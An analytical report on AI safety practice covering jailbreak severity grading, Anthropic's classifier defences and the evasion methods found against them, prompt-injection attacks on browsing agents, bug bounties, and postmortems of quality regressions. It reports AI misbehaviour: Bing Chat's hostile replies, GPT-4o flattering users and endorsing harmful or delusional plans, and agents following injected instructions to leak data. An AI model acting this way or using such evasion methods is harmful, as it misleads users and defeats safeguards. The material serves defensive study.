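Extraction means getting a product to reveal its system prompt. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes Claude's prompts. A prompt that contains only instructions is of little use to an attacker. But if a shop has put a supplier's password in its chatbot's prompt, extraction is a data breach, and the shop should move the password somewhere the model can't read it.

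### Judging severity before motive

A hobbyist looking for a funny screenshot, a researcher writing a paper and a criminal can all send the same prompt. Once the hobbyist posts it, the criminal can copy it. A developer therefore has to work out what the prompt can do before asking who sent it. The sender's motive matters later, when the developer decides whether to pay them, warn them or close their account.

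| Question | How to check | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reproduce? | Run it many times from new accounts | Works once in hundreds of tries | Works almost every time |
| Does it work across topics? | Try the technique on other forbidden requests | Answers one question | Answers most questions in a dangerous field |
| How much real help does it give? | Ask a specialist to compare the answer with existing tools and books | Vague, wrong or in any textbook | Speeds up an expert's work |
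| Can it spread? | Search for it online and see whether a novice can use it | Takes months of specialist work to find | One message that anyone can paste |

A model's answers vary, so engineers have to repeat an attack. A jailbreak that works once in 20 tries may look unreliable, but at that rate 60 independent tries give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Repetition helps less if the attacker can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

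Breadth matters because dangerous projects take many steps. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, consider an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers will get them all about 0.6 per cent of the time. This is a rough guide, since the attacker could fill some gaps from books or partial answers.

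Some jailbreaks also make the model less competent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, using two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one attack and to 49 per cent with the other. A developer that checks only whether the model refused will overrate such attacks.

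A jailbreak made for one model can also work on later models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Other jailbreaks work on many companies' products. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, described jailbreaks that affected ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, among others. It considered them low in severity on their own but warned that they were more dangerous because they worked across the industry.

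Anthropic uses similar questions in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. The scale scores how far the output takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the output adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

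One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic's staff may raise the calculated level but not lower it. This makes it harder to play down an embarrassing flaw, although the company still chooses the scores. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026 modelled on the one for ordinary software flaws. A shared scale would let outsiders challenge a developer's rating using the same criteria as the developer.

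### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Within about a week, people reported angry and confused replies in long conversations. Prakash (2023) describes an exchange in which the bot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after the person questioning it turned out to be a journalist. Researchers and journalists also got it to reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

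On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. Microsoft defined a turn as one question and one reply, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits*. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one hostile reply can make another more likely. Starting a new conversation clears that record.

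The fix also affected harmless conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that Bing declined to answer even "How are you?" Testers asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February, and on 8 March it raised the limits to 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day, as Digital Trends reported. By 1 June the limits had reached 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

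Raising the cap in steps let Microsoft check after each increase whether the hostile replies came back. The company attributed the March increase to engineering progress, but the limits alone don't show which of its changes improved the bot.

### Four repairs and their gaps

A developer that knows how an attack works can choose a more targeted repair than a cap on everyone.

Blocking the exact text of a jailbreak prompt takes minutes and is worth doing while thousands of people are copying it. But anyone can get around the block by changing a few words, and a filter broad enough to catch every variation will also catch harmless messages.

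A classifier can recognise the same request in many wordings. It learns from examples, so it may miss a request disguised in a way those examples don't cover. It also uses computing power on every message.

Retraining changes the model wherever it runs, including in products whose builders added no filter, but it is slow and may not achieve much alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from people hired to attack Claude against different protections. The prompts succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with it. Adding a classifier for requests cut the figure to 2 per cent, and adding another for replies cut it to 0.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure was probably so low because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

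More capable models do not necessarily resist jailbreaks better. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance, and that investment in safeguards matters more.

Limiting what an agent may do protects the user even when an attacker has fooled the model. An agent that can't send email, for example, can't forward the user's messages to the attacker. But the user may want the agent to send email. The agent could ask for approval first, but people who have to approve every action soon stop reading what they approve.

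Developers combine fixes because each one misses some attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of training, isolated environments, blocking and monitoring. Extra layers help most when they fail in different cases from the others.

### Anthropic's defensive classifiers

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built classifiers in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals.
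2. A model without safety training wrote requests and replies of both kinds.
3. Software translated, reworded and disguised these examples to add variety.
4. The researchers trained one classifier to check requests and another to check each reply as the model writes it, so that the system can stop a reply halfway.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

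None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine answered more than six. The most successful participant answered six questions in full detail across all their reports. Many of the best attacks exploited the grading, for instance by producing answers that scored points because they were very long.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. Human attackers did not target this version, but in automated tests with new kinds of attack it blocked more than 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 (0.38 per cent) and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

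Attackers later found two weaknesses in the design. They could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or get the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. This took 50 per cent more computing, so they put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it to select the suspicious exchanges.

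In the final version, a probe does this first check. The probe is a small calculation on the model's internal activity, and it needs almost no extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

In the table comparing the systems, a "high-risk flaw" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

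| System | High-risk flaws | Attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and reply read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the earlier design added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the final design would add less than 1 per cent.

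Cunningham and colleagues report a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent for their own copy of the earlier design. They compare their rate with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger.

How much the probe improved security is also uncertain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw. If that system were no more secure than the two-stage system without a probe, they would still have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one. There is stronger evidence that reading requests and replies together improves security. Attackers found eight flaws in 993,000 attempts on the three systems that do this, less than half the rate for the earlier design, although the questions and rewards varied between tests.

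No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final system, though one may still exist. Experts outside the programme broke the two-stage version with automated tools and a lot of effort.

Wrongful refusals are partly a matter of choice. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its hacking classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". It also blocked authorised break-in tests until it could better identify the professionals who do them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, so a developer can't get a good score by refusing everything.

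Outside tests show that some developers' models are much harder to jailbreak than others. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get forbidden help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt is independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. A developer that watches for repeated attempts could close the account before then.

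### Prompt injection in browsing agents

Since 1995, web browsers have followed a rule called the same-origin policy, which largely prevents one website from reading another's data. A browsing agent weakens this protection because it can read every site the user can. University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in early 2026. In four of them, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent expose data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

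That summer, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to leak login details, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, and another planted false material in an agent's memory, where it could affect later tasks. In a review of 100 agents already in use, only 11 per cent withstood a single hostile document, according to *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026).

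Developers' own figures look much better. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13 per cent of injections in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These figures are averages over a set of attacks on a model, while researchers who break a browser are looking for one attack that works on a whole product. Even at the 97.13 per cent rate, if 10,000 agents visited a page containing an injection and 2.87 per cent obeyed it, the attacker would control about 290 of them.

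PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has an interest in showing the danger is real, but its result agrees with the other research.

Developers should therefore assume that an agent will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. A browser could keep the agent out of the user's bank account unless the task requires access, and ask for confirmation before a payment. Warning users to be careful is not enough, because some attacks don't need the user to do anything. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker steal data in this way.

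### Bounties and legal protection for testers

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws privately. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban testers who follow its rules.

Outsiders find problems that staff miss. In the bounty programme that tested Anthropic's prototype classifiers, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after the classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier on its own would not have revealed the error.

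Outsiders also need a reason to report what they find. Honest testing looks like an attack and may break a product's terms of use, so a researcher without legal protection may stay silent. Payment can make private reporting more attractive than selling a flaw or posting it for attention. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

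Reports are useful only if the developer acts on them, and current practice is weak. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. He found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Several others pay for reports of flaws, but a bounty for ordinary software bugs doesn't necessarily cover jailbreaks.

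A safe harbour can guard against criminals who pose as testers by setting conditions for protection that an extortionist could not meet, such as stopping once a flaw is proven, copying as little data as possible and reporting promptly.

A deadline after which researchers may publish a jailbreak puts pressure on a slow developer, but some jailbreaks exploit abilities that the developer can't quickly change. Publishing one that unlocks help with biological weapons could do more harm than the developer's delay. Researchers could instead disclose that the flaw exists and how severe it is, and let a trusted third party verify the method.

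A developer also can't waive other people's rights. It can promise not to sue over an attack on its own systems, but the promise doesn't bind its suppliers or a public prosecutor.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the company. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage, gives both sides' accounts.

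Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty. Its agents entered Anthropic's systems through flaws in business software from other companies and reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

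Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts of the timing could be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful route. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

The companies disagree about what the break-in meant and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Cathedral called it a warning to American companies that ordinary business software can expose even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data.

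Cathedral and Anthropic both have commercial reasons for their positions, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, head of security at the software company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although many companies have the same weakness.

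The flaw needed urgent repair whatever Cathedral's motives, and Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier had fixed it. Whether Cathedral deserves a safe harbour depends on the bounty's exact rules and a full record of what its agents did. The accusation of incomplete disclosure is the most serious, because a company that doesn't know everything an intruder touched can't be sure it has closed every way in. Agents make full disclosure harder because they can take thousands of actions that no person watches. Bounty rules should therefore require testers to keep and hand over complete logs of their agents' actions, and should state whether suppliers' software is in scope.

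## Quality failures after an update

A product can get worse because its developer changed something, which engineers call a quality regression. Users often notice a regression before the developer does, but their complaints look much like the ones every popular product gets. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed postmortems of three such episodes between April 2025 and April 2026. In each, the developer had tested its changes before release and found no reason to hold them back.

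### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, and by the next day everyone had it. The new version praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

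OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

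For example, suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.0 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.0 to 5.5, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's evaluations of the new version generally looked good. In A/B tests, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the model felt off. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for flattery, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

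The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag flattery and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI should have given the warning more weight, even though it was vague. The favourable A/B results were weak evidence for the update because they measured users' approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A hunch is also weak grounds for cancelling a release, since staff may dislike a new tone that users come to prefer. But OpenAI could have tested the hunch by giving the old and new versions a few dozen bad business plans and counting how many each one praised.

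OpenAI watched the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that it was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the flattery. On Monday it started a rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the incident.

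The rollback did not end the problem, because OpenAI returned to a late-March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements over its predecessor in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when metrics are good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to test for flattery, let volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

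### Why flattery is also a safety failure

Flattering a user's plan for a cereal cafe is a quality failure that would, at worst, probably lose them their investment. But the same tendency can lead a model to applaud someone who has stopped taking their medicine or who wants to confront a neighbour while furious. OpenAI acknowledged that the April version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how this version endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

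A developer therefore needs its safety staff, not just the people who look after tone, to deal with flattery. OpenAI's safety tests before the launch concentrated on malicious users rather than people who sincerely believe a delusion. The company also said it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although many more people were using ChatGPT for it than a year earlier.

The harm done by this particular update is harder to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April version was live for only about four days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months. The cases are more relevant to the versions OpenAI left in service, but they don't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

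### Three bugs on Anthropic's servers

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude had got worse. Anthropic found three separate faults in the software that runs its models and explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | When it was active | What users saw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | From 5 August, worse from 29 August | Poorer answers from Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing from 4 September |
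| Token corruption | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Rollback |
| Top-k | From 25 or 26 August | Odd word choices, mainly from Haiku 3.5 | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then a more exact method |

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model, which could take in a million tokens at once. These requests got worse answers. At first the fault affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among its servers, which accidentally raised the share. It reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of Claude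 Code users had at least one message misrouted.

The other two faults affected how Claude chooses words. A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. The token-corruption fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting.

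The top-k fault instead removed good tokens. To avoid nonsense, the software picks from only the most probable tokens, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. If Claude gives "Paris" a 95 per cent probability as the capital of France and the method drops it, the software has to pick from tokens that share the remaining 5 per cent.

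Anthropic's engineers had seen part of this problem in December 2024, when they noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch between calculations done at different levels of precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed the fault in the approximate method, which the workaround had also been hiding. The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

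Anthropic received complaints from early August but could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules kept them from reading most of the faulty conversations.

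Some initial scepticism was reasonable. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison remarked that complaints about degraded quality often turn out to be unfounded. He was writing about an earlier notice in which Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers for 56.5 hours. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices from September, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

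Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and build tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy.

### How many trials it takes to detect a regression

A developer that compares two versions has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. If the versions are equally good, the comparison will wrongly report a difference 5 per cent of the time, and if the difference is real and as large as expected, the comparison will detect it 80 per cent of the time. For tasks that the product either passes or fails, the number of independent trials needed for each version is approximately

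*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the old success rate and *p*₂ the new one. The constant 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power. The difference between the rates is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many trials.

The table applies the formula to a product that normally succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks.

| What went wrong | New success rate | Trials needed per version |
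|---|---|---|
| The whole product gets slightly worse | 67% | about 3,760 |
| A fault halves success on 16% of requests | 64.4% | about 1,100 |
| A fault halves success on 0.8% of requests | 69.72% | about 422,000 |
| The same fault, tested only on affected requests | 35% | about 28 |

Anthropic does not say how much its routing fault lowered success. If the fault halved success on the 0.8 per cent of requests it affected, the average would have fallen by only 0.28 percentage points. Any fault confined to so few requests would have been hard to see in an average.

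Developers can run fewer trials by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Some questions are harder than others, and this pairing prevents one version from scoring higher just because it got easier questions. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. Without pairing, the test would need about 1,450 questions per version under the same assumptions. Both numbers are lower than the 3,760 for pass-or-fail tasks because Miller's example uses graded scores with no randomness in the answers.

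Small tests are much less sensitive. In another of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions, each answered once by each version, can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. Having each version answer every question ten times lowers that minimum to 7.5 points. Further repetition helps less and less, because it does not make the set of questions more representative.

Developers may also overestimate how precise their tests are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. The real uncertainty would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported figure, so a developer could mistake noise for a regression.

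Running more tests makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent evaluations at the 5 per cent significance level, a harmless change has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one. Investigating every failure wastes time, but a developer that gets used to ignoring failures will eventually ignore a real regression. The developer can repeat a failed evaluation on fresh questions before deciding whether to investigate.

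### Targeted tests and user reports

Restricting the test to the affected requests cuts the number of trials from about 422,000 to 28, as the last row of the table shows. A developer can benefit without knowing about the fault in advance by running a short test on each group of servers separately, so that averaging across groups doesn't hide a problem on one of them.

Another kind of targeted test checks for something that a product almost never does when it is working properly. If a fault puts Thai characters into one English reply in 10,000, a simple program that checks 30,000 replies has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process after the corruption fault.

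Developers can also look at the model's probabilities directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly asks a model for a single token and checks whether the probabilities have shifted. This is much cheaper than grading long answers, so the researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method detects changes but doesn't measure whether the answers got worse. Two providers that the researchers asked would not share details.

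Users unintentionally run a kind of targeted test by repeating the same sort of task. Suppose someone gives an assistant 20 tasks a day and 14 usually succeed. If sticky routing keeps that person on a faulty server that halves the success rate, only about seven will succeed, and the person will notice even though the developer's overall average hardly changes.

Their reports are still difficult to use. Even when the product is working properly, chance alone would give about 0.13 per cent of such users seven successes or fewer on a given day. Among a million users, 1,300 would have an honest complaint even though the developer had nothing to repair. To distinguish them from users affected by a real fault, engineers need to know what the complaints have in common, such as the server, software version or session length. A report that includes a session identifier is therefore far more useful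 than a post saying that the model has become stupid.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's next regression came from the harness and its settings. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, attributes it to three changes to Claude Code. Two of these also involved features meant to save time or computation.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
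|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. At high effort it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, and they could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off and reversed the change. The reversal may not have reached everyone at once. VentureBeat found that the public list of changes for 7 April mentioned business customers and people paying by usage, but not individual subscribers.

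The second change contained a programming error. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also store a processed copy of the conversation for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. When a user came back after more than an hour, that copy was gone and the servers had to process everything again. To reduce the cost, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the error made the software delete it at every later turn too. Claude kept working but repeatedly forgot why it had chosen its approach. Each deletion also forced the servers to reprocess more text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

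The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff use. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which the company called a corner case. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A test suite that always starts with a new session would never have triggered the error.

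The third change was a line added to the system prompt because Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

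A drop on one evaluation out of many could be due to chance, and Anthropic does not give the number of trials. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance less likely, though both may have answered the same questions. Removing the line was sensible anyway, since restoring longer answers had little downside.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after the announced reversal. The phrases the user quoted differ from the word limits Anthropic said it had removed, so the user and Anthropic could both be right.

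### How Anthropic answered the complaints

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 of her Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had gone from reading files before editing them to editing first, and that it more often stopped too early. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and the forum Hacker News. He said that one of the changes she cited only hid Claude's reasoning, which would distort an analysis of saved sessions. He defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users and explained how to raise it.

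When another user said that Claude rushed its work even at high effort, Cherny asked for a bug report so that his team could check whether there was a fault or the behaviour was "within variance". The request was fair, and Anthropic later said such reports had helped it find the problems. But the reasoning-deletion bug was active at the time, and raising the effort setting would not have fixed it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Microsoft researcher who found Claude "extremely sloppy" even at maximum effort.

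Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on 16 April that Anthropic had answered questions about the complaints by pointing to a 6 March post about changing the effort setting. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning-deletion bug six days before the article appeared, but did not publish its full explanation until a week after it.

Many users felt that Anthropic had dismissed them. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who said the company had "gaslit" them, and some who had cancelled their subscriptions. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, said the episode had made people question the quality of their own work. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but thought a month was too long to wait for it.

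Cherny's best-known denial, "This is false," was a reply to the accusation that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. The denial was narrower than its critics suggest, and the postmortem contains no evidence that Anthropic weakened the product on purpose. But Cherny was wrong to treat the known settings change as an adequate explanation when people were describing symptoms it did not explain.

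Users also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, but told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure. The postmortem does say that medium effort made usage limits last longer and that deleting old reasoning was meant to make returning to a session cheaper. Saving computation was therefore part of the reason for two of the changes, but this doesn't show that Anthropic knew how much they would reduce quality.

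Some of the evidence against Anthropic was weak. The most widely shared test result showed Opus 4.6's accuracy falling from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent, but VentureBeat reports that the first figure came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both tests, the score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent. Nolan cites figures from the security firm Veracode showing that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, barely worse than the older Opus 4.1 at 51 per cent. Axios mentions another possible explanation for the perceived decline, that people get used to an impressive tool and start to notice its flaws.

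Laurenzo's evidence was much better, but the postmortem does not fully explain it. The decline she reported began in February, before any of the three changes. Cherny had mentioned a 9 February change that let the model decide how long to think. That change or the hidden reasoning might explain the early part of the decline, but the postmortem examines neither.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, who argues that customers need notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic could have posted in March that it was investigating reports of lower quality. If the reports had turned out to be unfounded, the notice would have been slightly embarrassing. Without a notice, developers spent weeks looking for faults in their own prompts and code.

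### Would the promises of 2025 have prevented the failures of 2026?

OpenAI's promises did not bind Anthropic, but Anthropic could have learned from them as well as from its own.

| Failure in 2026 | Most relevant promise from 2025 | Would it have prevented the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | OpenAI: early testing by volunteers, more weight for hands-on judgement | Probably, if the volunteers did demanding work |
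| Deletion of earlier reasoning | Anthropic: continuous evaluations on live systems | Only if the tests resumed idle sessions |
| Instruction to be brief | Anthropic: more sensitive evaluations | Yes, if engineers had run them on the prompt before release |

The brevity instruction is the clearest case. Anthropic found the 3 per cent drop within four days of the release by running a broader set of evaluations. Running them before the release would have delayed only one line of a prompt.

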